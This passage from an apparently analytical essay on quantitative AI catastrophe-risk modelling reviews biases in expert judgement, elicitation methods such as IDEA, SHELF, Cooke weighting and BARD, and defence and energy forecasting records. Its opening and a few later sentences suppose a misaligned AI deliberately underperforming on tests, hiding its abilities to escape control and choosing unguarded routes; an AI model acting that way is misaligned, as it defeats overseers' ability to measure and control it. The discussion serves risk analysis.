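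SaferAI thinks its method could also work for the other systemic risks in the EU code, including loss of control, because they too involve an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. It does not claim this for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Its claim therefore leaves out much of Bales's polycrisis.

Loss of control is also a doubtful fit, because there is no baseline without AI and a yearly average means little for a permanent loss that can happen only once. A misaligned system might also deliberately do badly on a test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that tests that understate AI capabilities would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and that this possibility could outweigh every other input. The problem is probably worst for loss of control, because a system that intends to escape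 human control has the strongest reason to hide its abilities.

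## Bias in the expert judgements that fill the models

There are no yearly records of loss of control over AI, so experts have to supply almost everything in a model of it, from the list of variables to the entries in the tables. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s and found errors that both professionals and students make. The kind of error depends on which part of the model the expert is filling in.

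### Missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. One group of students saw a full tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. All three groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

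Students with the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "other". They put 14 per cent there and spread the rest over the branches shown. The team repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

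| Group | Branches removed | "Other" should be | "Other" was | Share of the missing failures moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people. But the last column, calculated from the averages they report, suggests that the mechanics did more than twice as well as students with the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so some of the difference may be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

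In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. An incomplete tree can therefore lower the estimate of total risk as well as distort the shares assigned to each cause. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested several explanations and identified a general one, that people judge by the causes that come to mind. Vague categories made the problem worse.

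Drivers know common reasons a car won't start, such as a flat battery, but nobody has a complete tree of the ways we could lose control of AI. The invented story, for example, has no branch for a foreign government stealing the system. Henrion's base rate for unlisted causes would cover these routes, but experts who estimate it while looking at the diagram will probably set it too low. It is safer to ask each expert to list routes to catastrophe before seeing anyone else's diagram.

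### Overconfidence and anchoring

In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, rather than the 99 per cent that those odds imply. At a million to one, they were right 90 per cent of the time. A different group did slightly better after a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, but they were still right only 83 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. Such extreme judgements are common in catastrophe models. Each zero in Pilditch's table, for instance, amounts to infinite odds that a combination of conditions will not lead to catastrophe.

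People also give ranges that are too narrow. When they try to give a range that is 98 per cent likely to contain the true value, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it too little. The number can also come from someone else, so an expert who has just read Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for a premise may stay close to it.

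Experience doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range that was meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed. If their errors had been independent, seven well-calibrated engineers would all miss less than 1 per cent of the time. But they were judging the same embankment and may have made the same mistake.

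A larger body of evidence comes from studies collected by the mathematician Roger Cooke, in which experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields whose true values the researchers knew or would soon learn. In a 2018 analysis of 320 of these experts, Abigail Colson and Cooke found that 227 failed a standard statistical test of whether their ranges matched the true values. Most were therefore poorly calibrated even on their own subject, but a substantial minority did well.

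Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning a few are enormous. Adding more experts may therefore not make the average more stable, because one extreme answer can outweigh all the others. This is a serious problem for quantities such as the damage from a cyberattack, and less serious for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Even so, one careless answer of 10 per cent can dominate the average for an event that everyone else puts at one in a million.

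### Errors in conditional probabilities

Experts often confuse the probability of an effect given its cause with the probability of the cause given its effect. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, use a training problem about a swimmer who fails a drug test. One per cent of swimmers cheat, and the test detects 95 per cent of cheats but also wrongly accuses 2 per cent of honest athletes. Many people would conclude that the swimmer is 95 per cent likely to have cheated. The correct figure is

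(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.32

because honest swimmers are so much more common. A second positive test raises the probability to 96 per cent. It drops to 49 per cent when the swimmer's doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can cause positive results.

The same confusion could affect the warning incident in the AI story. In the earlier illustrative numbers, a misaligned system has a 40 per cent chance of causing an incident, but the probability of misalignment given an incident is 67 per cent. An expert who entered 67 per cent in the table for incidents would make the model overstate both probabilities. It helps to ask experts only for the probability of effects given their causes and let the network calculate the reverse.

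Experts can also overrate the probability of a detailed story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that experts and lay people often rate two events happening together as more probable than one of them happening at all, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations, and another group estimated the probability of the break only. The first group gave the higher probability. The invasion makes the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, but requiring both events makes it less probable. A catastrophe scenario with named companies and dates could mislead its readers in the same way.

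A Bayesian network rules out the conjunction fallacy, because adding a condition never raises the product of the probabilities. But it doesn't prevent a related error. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) describes how people tend to give an event a higher probability when someone "unpacks" it into the specific ways it could happen.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors to estimate the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50 per cent on average. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The longer list also lowered the estimated probability of gastroenteritis from 31 to 16 per cent, although the patient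 was the same.

The effect was larger when each doctor considered only one possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for one to ten years, or live more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164 per cent. Medical students did much better with only two possible outcomes. One group put his chance of leaving hospital alive at 78 per cent and another put his chance of dying there at 21 per cent, which add up to 99 per cent.

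These results suggest that a survey asking separate experts about AI takeover, AI-assisted war and engineered pandemics would produce too high a total. They also complicate the dispute over Carlsmith's premises, because splitting a catastrophe into alternative routes tends to raise the estimate, while splitting one route into successive steps tends to lower it. However, in six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that unpacking an event can often make it seem less likely, especially when people were already thinking of the details. A longer list may therefore add little for AI specialists who discuss takeover every week.

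### Errors that experts share

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten experts have read the same few papers, so that the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. Their average is then about as accurate as that of 1.8 independent experts, and the average of a thousand such experts would be no more accurate than that of two independent ones. Many people who estimate AI risk have read Carlsmith, and language-model estimators draw on the same sources.

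Experts in a meeting may also defer to a famous colleague, although Cooke writes in Resources magazine that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. Anonymous answers reduce deference but don't stop people from answering strategically. An employee of an AI company might give a low risk estimate to avoid regulation, and a campaigner might give a high one to encourage it. Anonymity could even make this easier. Asking for written reasons helps a little, because other experts can then challenge them.

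### Three procedures for collecting judgements

SaferAI's ransomware scenario used the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to prevent anchoring on the best guess. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss their reasons and any ambiguous wording. Finally, they answer again in private and the organiser averages these second answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

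Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved the answers further. This supports the protocol for questions that resolve within months, but the participants could study the reef's past, while experts judging AI catastrophes have no comparable record.

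The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) also starts with private estimates, but the experts then have to agree on one probability distribution. A facilitator shows them their individual distributions and leads a discussion. The experts then decide what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it. The discussion lets them combine different pieces of knowledge, which averaging can't do, and the record of it is useful to later readers. However, a confident speaker can sway the result, so the method depends heavily on the facilitator. Researchers have tested SHELF's agreed distributions against known answers far less than they have tested Cooke's method.

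Cooke's method, performance weighting, gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert answers both the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field, usually by giving a median and a range. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke explain in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* that the weight combines statistical accuracy with informativeness. An expert who always answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" is never wrong but gets little credit, because the range is uninformative. The organiser then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

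*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining answers from 530 experts on 580 calibration questions. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result was 46 per cent better than the simplest method, averaging their medians. Using performance weights instead of equal weights was 65 per cent better than the simplest method. An earlier version (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gave 29 and 58 per cent, so the exact figures are sensitive to the details of the analysis.

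The differences in skill between experts seem to be real in most panels but not all. The earlier version tested 49 studies for whether the best scorers were just lucky, and calculated that anyone who ruled out luck in all of them should expect to be wrong about ten times. A fair test of the weights also needs questions that were not used to set them. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* reports such a test, a cross-validation of 62 studies, in which performance weighting again did better. Cooke developed the method and did much of this research, so tests by other teams would be valuable.

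### BARD

These three procedures mostly produce numbers for a model that somebody has already drawn. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) also covers drawing the model. A team led from Monash University in Australia developed it for a US intelligence community research programme, to help analysts with no training in Bayesian networks build one together.

The group works through six steps, in which it explores the problem, chooses variables, draws arrows between them, fills in the probabilities, tests the network on particular cases and writes a report. At every step, analysts must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They then discuss the attempts under pseudonyms and can revise their own or go back to an earlier step. A facilitator combines the best parts into a group network, or the group adopts the version its members rate highest.

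Analysts can enter probabilities as numbers or as standard phrases such as "very likely". If they leave entries blank, the software divides the remaining probability equally among the states. This saves time, but it would be dangerous in a catastrophe model, where leaving the row for whether a catastrophe occurs blank would give catastrophe a 50 per cent probability.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the whole BARD system in a randomised experiment with 256 people. They assigned 198 to 25 teams of six to nine, which used BARD after two hours of compulsory training. The other 58 worked alone with Google's office software and had general training in reasoning and lessons in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, both groups worked on three problems, two of which contained traps. In one, a newly confirmed cause should explain away another. In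 the other, two pieces of evidence could share the same error, so the second should count for less than it seems to.

Six markers gave a point for each correct answer and each relevant observation in the final reports, and half a point for partial observations. They weren't told which group had written each report, but BARD's template could reveal it. To check for bias, the team disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group. The disguise made no detectable difference to the marks.

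| Problem | Mean score, individuals | Mean score, BARD teams | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Software error (one cause explains away another) | 6.9 | 18.3 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack (evidence with shared errors) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 |

The effect size is Glass's Δ, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. The programme's first target was 0.25, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large, so BARD did very well.

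However, the experiment compared teams with individuals, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the networks and how much from working together. Korb and colleagues lacked the money for a third condition with teams using ordinary software. About half the participants in each condition also dropped out, though the researchers doubt that this explains much of the difference.

An earlier experiment partly separates the effect of the software from the effect of working in a team. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave 29 people a version of BARD without the group features and compared them with 30 people using a word processor. The effect size was 0.85 for the whole report and 1.62 for the questions the problems explicitly asked, so building a network seems to help even someone working alone. The effect for teams was larger,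 1.7 on average, which Korb and colleagues suggest shows the added value of collaboration. But the teams earned only 41 per cent of the available points, compared with 48 per cent for people using the software alone. The gap was wider in the team experiment mainly because its comparison group earned only 17 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the comparison group in the earlier experiment. The earlier participants worked in a laboratory and could win bonuses of up to £250, which may explain why both groups did better.

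A more basic limitation is that the problems included the probabilities, so participants did not have to estimate them. The experiment shows that BARD helps people draw correct conclusions from good estimates, but not that it helps them make such estimates. Korb and colleagues call for research on whether it does.

There is also little evidence on missing branches. In another of the team's experiments, people improved their networks after seeing networks that supposedly came from other group members, with effect sizes from 0.5 to 1.3. But they chose their variables from a list the researchers had prepared, so they didn't have to notice that an important variable was missing, which the students with the pruned fault trees had failed to do.

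### What carries over to AI catastrophe

Several of these remedies don't depend on known answers, so AI modellers can use them without waiting for a catastrophe. They can ask experts to list causes themselves, answer privately before any discussion, and give ranges instead of single numbers. They can also average whole distributions, which accounted for much of the improvement in Cooke's data even with equal weights. However, all the evidence that these remedies work comes from questions that researchers could eventually score.

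Performance weighting is harder to transfer. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risk, but calibration questions have to resemble the questions of interest. Short-term forecasts about AI are the obvious candidates, and experts have a mixed record on those. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute scored the short-term questions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The specialists had given AI systems an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given them 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

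One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a probability of 8.6 per cent do happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on standard AI benchmarks. These errors probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be, but they suggest that AI specialists' older forecasts of capabilities were too cautious. Performance weights based on such questions would favour people who expected rapid progress, who may or may not be good judges of whether a misaligned system would escape control or how a government would respond to a warning.

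Calibration questions could instead be based on the individual arrows in a model. For the invented story, experts could predict how long a company will test its next system if a rival releases one first, or whether a government will pass a new rule within six months of a serious incident. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they are. This limit offers another check on experts, because anyone whose estimates imply that there should already have been several attacks would have to explain why there haven't. For permanent loss of control, this check can rule out only very high estimates, and it gets weaker as AI systems become more capable than those in use during the years without such a loss.

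## The record in defence and intelligence

Since the late 1960s, defence and intelligence agencies have tried cross-impact matrices, Bayesian updating and morphological analysis on real problems. They could sometimes have checked their forecasts within months but rarely recorded how accurate they were. Most of the surviving evidence is about whether experts' answers were coherent or whether readers liked the reports.

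### A trial on a decision already made

Schindler describes how Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, tried their 1968 cross-impact program on the US government's earlier decision to deploy the Minuteman nuclear missile. They listed relevant events from publications, expert interviews and their own opinions. They then estimated each event's probability and date, and how strongly it would promote or hinder each of the others. The computer ran through the matrix 1,000 times, determining an event's outcome first if it had to come before others.

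This program used a simpler rule than the odds calculation in Gordon's later version. If an event had probability P and another event occurred, the new probability was

P + s × P × (1 − P)

where s, between −1 and +1, combined the direction and strength of the influence with the time it had to take effect. Selwyn Enzer, who developed later versions of the method, objected that this allows large changes only when P is near 0.5. An event with a probability of 0.20 can rise to 0.36 at most, and no single influence can more than double a probability. In the illustrative Bayesian network used earlier, learning that a system is misaligned raises the probability of catastrophe fivefold, from 2.2 to 11.1 per cent, which the 1968 rule could not represent. The program also assumed that an event's failure to occur had no effect on the others, which Gordon and Hayward themselves considered an oversimplification.

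Ranking the events by their final probabilities gave a sequence that Gordon and Hayward found plausible, although they recognised that others were just as consistent. This is a very weak test of accuracy, because they knew that the government had deployed the missile when they chose the events and made all the estimates themselves. They could have unintentionally included the events that led to deployment and left out those that nearly prevented it. A single decision also can't show whether probabilities are well calibrated, because a method that gave deployment 60 per cent and one that gave it 95 per cent would both look right. A fairer trial would need many decisions and estimators who didn't know the outcomes.

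Gordon and Hayward also applied the program to the future of transport, where they couldn't know the outcome. Of the future modes, fast underground trains rose most in probability. Long-distance trains still mostly run above ground, but a probability can rise a lot and still be low, so even this result is hard to count as a failure.

### Forecasting wars that did not happen

In 1973 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up small teams to try unfamiliar methods of political analysis, on the orders of its director, William Colby. Their first major project used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of military attacks (Heuer, 1978, *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*). Between 1974 and 1976, panels of analysts considered a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and its neighbours.

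Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, explains how the Middle East panel worked. The analysts considered four hypotheses about the next 30 days:

- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria plans to attack Israel.
- Israel plans to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt plans to renounce its disengagement agreement.

Each analyst gave the hypotheses starting probabilities that added up to 100 per cent. In each round, the analysts sent a coordinator any reports they thought relevant, such as accounts of a minister's speech or a troop movement. The coordinator circulated a combined list without the contributors' names. Each analyst then worked alone to estimate how likely each report would be if each hypothesis were true, and Bayes' rule was used to update that analyst's probabilities from these estimates.

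Schweitzer's example has only two hypotheses, that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria and that it isn't. An analyst gives the offensive a probability of 10 per cent. Israel's finance minister then says that the economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks there is a 99 per cent chance of such a statement if Israel is planning an attack and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. The new probability of an offensive is

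(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.12

The statement has little effect because the minister would probably have made it anyway. But eleven independent reports of the same strength would raise the probability from 10 to 54 per cent. If the analyst had put the chance of each report appearing when no attack was planned at 75 per cent instead of 80, the result would be 70 per cent. Few people could say whether 75 or 80 per cent was right for a minister's remark. The reports may also not be independent, since several ministers could be repeating one government message. Schweitzer's team asked analysts to rate only one of any set of overlapping reports, but the analysts had to notice the overlap themselves.

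Bayes' rule had a firmer basis when applied to aerial photographs. In another of Schweitzer's examples, interpreters might expect to see a group of ten tanks in 90 per cent of motorised rifle battalions but only 10 per cent of infantry units. The interpreters at first made informed guesses at these figures, but could later base them on studies of units whose type they knew. Nobody had a similar collection of ministers' remarks, some followed by war and some not.

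None of the wars on the panels' lists broke out during the periods the panels covered. The Vietnam series covered the 1974 dry season, so it missed the offensive that defeated South Vietnam a year later, which would have been its best test. Schweitzer says the panels succeeded at predicting "non-events" but acknowledges that their predictive value is hard to judge until one of the feared events happens.

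The Middle East series ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976, or about 20 periods of 30 days. If each period independently had a 1 per cent chance of hostilities, the probability that all 20 would be quiet is 82 per cent. At 5 per cent the probability is 36 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is less than 0.1 per cent. Most analysts started by giving the three hostile hypotheses a total of between 5 and 30 per cent. The quiet record therefore counts against forecasts that stayed at 30 per cent, but it is only weak evidence for a 1 per cent risk over a 5 per cent risk. A forecaster who said "no war" every month would also have been right every time. The hypotheses were about plans, so an attack that a government planned and then abandoned could have gone unnoticed.

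Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuitions did. This was an advantage when no war came, but it could be dangerous when an attacker hides its preparations. Egypt, for example, disguised its preparations for the 1973 war as exercises. Schweitzer recommends the method only for activities that produce early signs and for questions with a rich flow of information. A misaligned AI system that conceals its aims may not produce early signs.

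Some analysts on the panels also manipulated their estimates to get the result they wanted, though Schweitzer calls this rare. The early reports had put analysts' names beside their lines on the Bayesian charts. The team removed the names and added a separate chart on a related question, on which analysts could express a personal hunch under their own names. Schweitzer says this almost entirely solved the problem, but gives no figures.

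The method did make the steps of an analysis repeatable. If two analysts disagreed, a reader could see which reports they interpreted differently. That is useful, but different people could still reach very different probabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) mentions considerable disagreement among expert forecasters about whether a given crisis would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The Carnegie project held three workshops in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the probability of escalation in specific hypothetical crises. Policymakers might face such crises, but nobody can score the forecasts for crises that never happen.

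### Reports that readers liked

CIA analysts were often sceptical of the new methods and sometimes hostile. Heuer, who headed the unit responsible for the methods, said that Colby's support "opened many doors—and minds" and that analysts who took part typically said afterwards that the work was interesting and worthwhile. Schweitzer suspected that the Bayesian reports might owe much of their success to their short format and clear charts rather than to the accuracy of their estimates.

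The CIA first used cross-impact analysis to forecast events in Rhodesia, where a white-minority government was fighting a guerrilla war. Heuer writes that the technique was "very well received by the country analysts" and seemed promising for complex situations, but he doesn't compare its forecasts with what happened. He could soon have done so, because Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe under majority rule in 1980. Without that comparison, we know only that the analysts found the method useful for organising their thoughts, which could be true even if the forecasts were poor.

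Heuer's unit did try to test whether another model, a modified version of one by the political scientist Ted Gurr, could predict changes in the potential for political violence. Panels of experts estimated 18 variables for each important political group in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia, and updated their estimates every month for six months. The results were mixed, and Heuer concluded that the model would need considerable changes. This is a reason not to assume that the Rhodesia forecasts would have scored well, though we can't infer their accuracy from a test of another model.

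The US military's Defense Intelligence Agency measured readers' opinions more formally. Its director in 1976, Samuel Wilson, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial the agency began that January. Analysts gave each judgement a percentage for how likely it was to be right and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources.

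At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 (17 per cent) replied. Most respondents favoured the percentages and said that numbers increased their confidence in the agency's judgements, but they had little enthusiasm for the letters. A majority of 128 could be as few as 65 people, or 9 per cent of those asked, and readers who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. In April 1977 another study, based on interviews with 97 users and producers of intelligence, found little concern about the lack of a numerical scale, and none of them mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow.

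The survey also didn't test whether the percentages were accurate. Greater confidence in the judgements is an improvement only if they are reliable. If events that analysts rated 90 per cent likely happened only 60 per cent of the time, the numbers would have made readers more confident in bad forecasts. Weather forecasters can learn from frequent feedback, but Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the agency's reports, recalled that the agency didn't consistently track whether its judgements were right. He also thought that some analysts had too little training.

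In July 1976 the agency extended the percentages to all major judgements in its short intelligence notices and dropped the letters. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. It might have produced a useful record of calibration if anyone had recorded the outcomes. Without the letters, readers could no longer tell whether an analyst had given an event 50 per cent because good sources conflicted or because there were hardly any sources. Readers need to know this when deciding whether to collect more information.

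Marchio hasn't found a definitive reason why the practice ended. He thinks one of the most important causes was that the officials who had pushed for it left. Others were doubts about whether analysts could quantify uncertainty and fears that percentages would look more precise than they were. Nobody had measured accuracy, so neither supporters nor critics could settle the argument with results.

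### Seventy-five estimates and no consistent pair

Schindler's June 1979 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School gives a much more detailed account of what can go wrong. Schindler, a navy lieutenant, wanted to know whether cross-impact analysis could help officials choose a response during a crisis. Ten participants considered a fictional war that began in southern Afghanistan and drew in Iran, Pakistan and the Soviet Union. They proposed 29 possible developments and US responses, and rated the probability and importance of each. Schindler then selected six, including Soviet and Afghan forces taking control of Baluchistan and the United States sending a carrier task force to the Indian Ocean.

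Six events form 15 pairs, and each participant made five estimates per pair, for a total of 75. For each event in a pair, participants judged how its probability would change if the other had already happened and if it hadn't. They also judged which event would probably come first if both occurred.

Schindler averaged the answers and used them to calculate the probabilities of eight possible outcomes for each pair, such as the first event happening and then the second. All 15 pairs had at least one "probability" below 0 or above 1, and some were above 30. Schindler therefore couldn't generate scenarios or compare the US responses, which had been the purpose of the exercise.

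This was a test of coherence, and the thesis suggests several reasons for the failure. Participants complained that the forms were monotonous and the wording tortuous. The questions identified events by number and referred to their "prior occurrence" or "prior non-occurrence", instead of asking, for example, what would follow if the Soviet Union enlarged its fleet. Participants may also have lost track of earlier answers. They received the questions in two batches, with two days for each, and the question about which event came first was separate from the others about the same pair.

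Schindler's more basic explanation is that people may not think about a crisis as a set of separate events with probabilities. When the group suggested events, one person's idea often led to another that would follow from it or respond to it. Participants who think in such chains may find it hard to give an event a probability that ignores the rest of the chain. Schindler proposed either training people to think in probabilities or finding a different way to record how one event affects another. Schindler also recommended an interactive program that shows people the range of answers consistent with what they have already said. The software Roponen and Salo later developed can calculate such ranges.

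Averaging may also have caused some of the incoherence, because averaging coherent experts' answers can produce incoherent ones. Suppose one expert gives event m a probability of 0.9 and thinks that event n will happen if and only if m does. Another gives m a probability of 0.1 and thinks that n will happen if and only if m doesn't. Both therefore give n a probability of 0.9. In their averaged answers, n has a probability of 0.5 if m happens and 0.5 if it doesn't, but an overall probability of 0.9, which is impossible. Schindler's results therefore don't show how many of the ten participants were individually incoherent.

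Weak influences make the check especially sensitive to small errors. Suppose, ignoring the order of events, an expert gives n a probability of 0.60 overall, 0.66 if m happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. These estimates imply that m has a probability of 0.40. If the overall estimate were 0.64 instead, the implied probability of m would double to 0.80. Few people can judge political events to within four percentage points, so many pairs may fail the check even when the experts' general views make sense.

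Schindler then ranked the eight outcomes for each pair to look for a pattern in the answers. In seven of the 15 pairs, the ranks formed a mirror image: the outcome ranked first was matched with its opposite-cause counterpart in last place, the second with the seventh, and so on. If every ranking were equally likely, a given pair would show this pattern about 1 per cent of the time. Schindler concluded that the participants had been logically consistent in those seven cases, even though their answers didn't work as probabilities.

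That conclusion is doubtful. Schindler noticed the pattern in the results before testing it, which makes an impressive-looking match easier to find. The eight values for each pair also came from the same few answers, so the formulas may make some rankings more likely than others. Even if the participants had a consistent way of thinking, an analyst couldn't use their answers to calculate the probability of a catastrophe without knowing what the numbers meant.

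### Fields for planning

Swedish and Norwegian defence researchers have used morphological analysis mainly to define problems and choose scenarios for planning, not to forecast. Examples include Ritchey's work on Swedish bomb-shelter policy and the defence-planning exercise that Johansen describes. Similarly, a forecasting handbook in the reading room of the Defense Intelligence Agency lists morphological analysis under "structuring techniques" and cross-impact analysis under "probabilistic forecasting".

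A morphological field gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration, but it is wrong if it excludes a combination that later happens. Anyone with access to an old field could compare it with later events. For example, they could check whether a pre-2014 field of threats to Norway included a combination resembling Russia's seizure of Crimea, in which soldiers without insignia took territory with little fighting. To test repeatability, two groups could build fields for the same problem and compare which combinations they exclude. There seems to be no published test of either kind.

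The best available evidence on repeatability is indirect. If a second group had repeated the Norwegian exercise and disagreed only about Russia's capacity, it would have planned for a different set of threats. A planner who wants broad coverage should therefore ask a second group to review the exclusions that remove the most scenarios.

### Attackers who respond to defences

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment covering 28 disease agents. Its model was a large event tree. Some branches represented terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and how to release it, and others represented what would happen next. The model multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined them with estimates of harm to calculate a risk for each agent, which the department could use to set priorities.

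The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). Its committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had affected the results, and parts of the model that were much more detailed than the data could support. It advised the department not to base decisions on the model until these problems had been fixed. The reviewers were able to find these faults by examining the equations and assumptions, without waiting for a biological attack.

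The committee also objected to the way the model treated terrorists' choices as if they were random events with fixed probabilities. A component in a reactor doesn't look for the weakest safety system, but a terrorist can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts think an attacker would use agent A with probability 0.8 and agent B with probability 0.2. An attack with A would kill 1,000 people on average and one with B would kill 900. The expected number of deaths per attack is

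0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 900 = 980

A vaccine then reduces the deaths caused by A to 100. If the probabilities stay the same, expected deaths fall to 260, a reduction of 73 per cent. But if attackers learn about the vaccine and all switch to B, expected deaths fall only to 900, a reduction of 8 per cent. A government that relied on the first calculation would greatly overestimate the vaccine's benefit.

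The committee recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent opponents who adapt to defences. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues argued that event trees should still be used alongside other methods. Probabilities remain useful partly because defenders don't know what attackers want or how much they have found out. Some attackers might never hear of the vaccine, or might know how to produce only agent A. Assuming that every attacker makes the best possible choice could therefore be as misleading as assuming that none adapts.

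In the example, the two assumptions give a range of 260 to 900 deaths. To narrow it, the analyst has to estimate how likely attackers are to switch agents if the government introduces the vaccine. In a Bayesian network, this means adding an arrow from the vaccine to the choice of agent, with separate probabilities for each policy. A model of a misaligned AI system needs similar arrows if the system can find out which routes people are guarding and choose a different one.

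## The record in energy planning and reactor safety

Energy planners and reactor engineers have used scenarios, forecasts and causal models for decades, and they can check more of their results against actual events than the defence agencies could. Energy agencies publish projections for particular years, so readers can compare them with the actual figures once those years have passed. Reactor engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown before any large power reactor had melted down, and three well-known accidents have happened since.

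### Energy scenarios built with cross-impact balances

Energy models calculate fuel use, costs and emissions from inputs such as population and economic growth. They don't explain what kind of society would produce those inputs, so some researchers first write a story about society and then translate it into numbers for the model. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 exercises of this kind and collected the strengths and difficulties described in 13 reports on cross-impact balances (CIB).

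In many of the 16 exercises, a group of experts or local people discussed the future and wrote a handful of scenarios. Other teams used cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), including one German study that found 1,725 scenarios and worked out four in detail.

Users of CIB reported that it made their scenarios more consistent and helped them find futures they would have overlooked. A few studies that tried both CIB and group discussion on the same problem seem to confirm this. In other cases, CIB narrowed the range of plausible outcomes. A study of steelmaking in Germany and China found that many combinations of cost assumptions were inconsistent, so the plausible gap in production costs was much smaller than it had looked. But the unexpected scenarios may be irrelevant and the narrower ranges wrong. The steel study looked ahead to 2030, so nobody can check its result yet.

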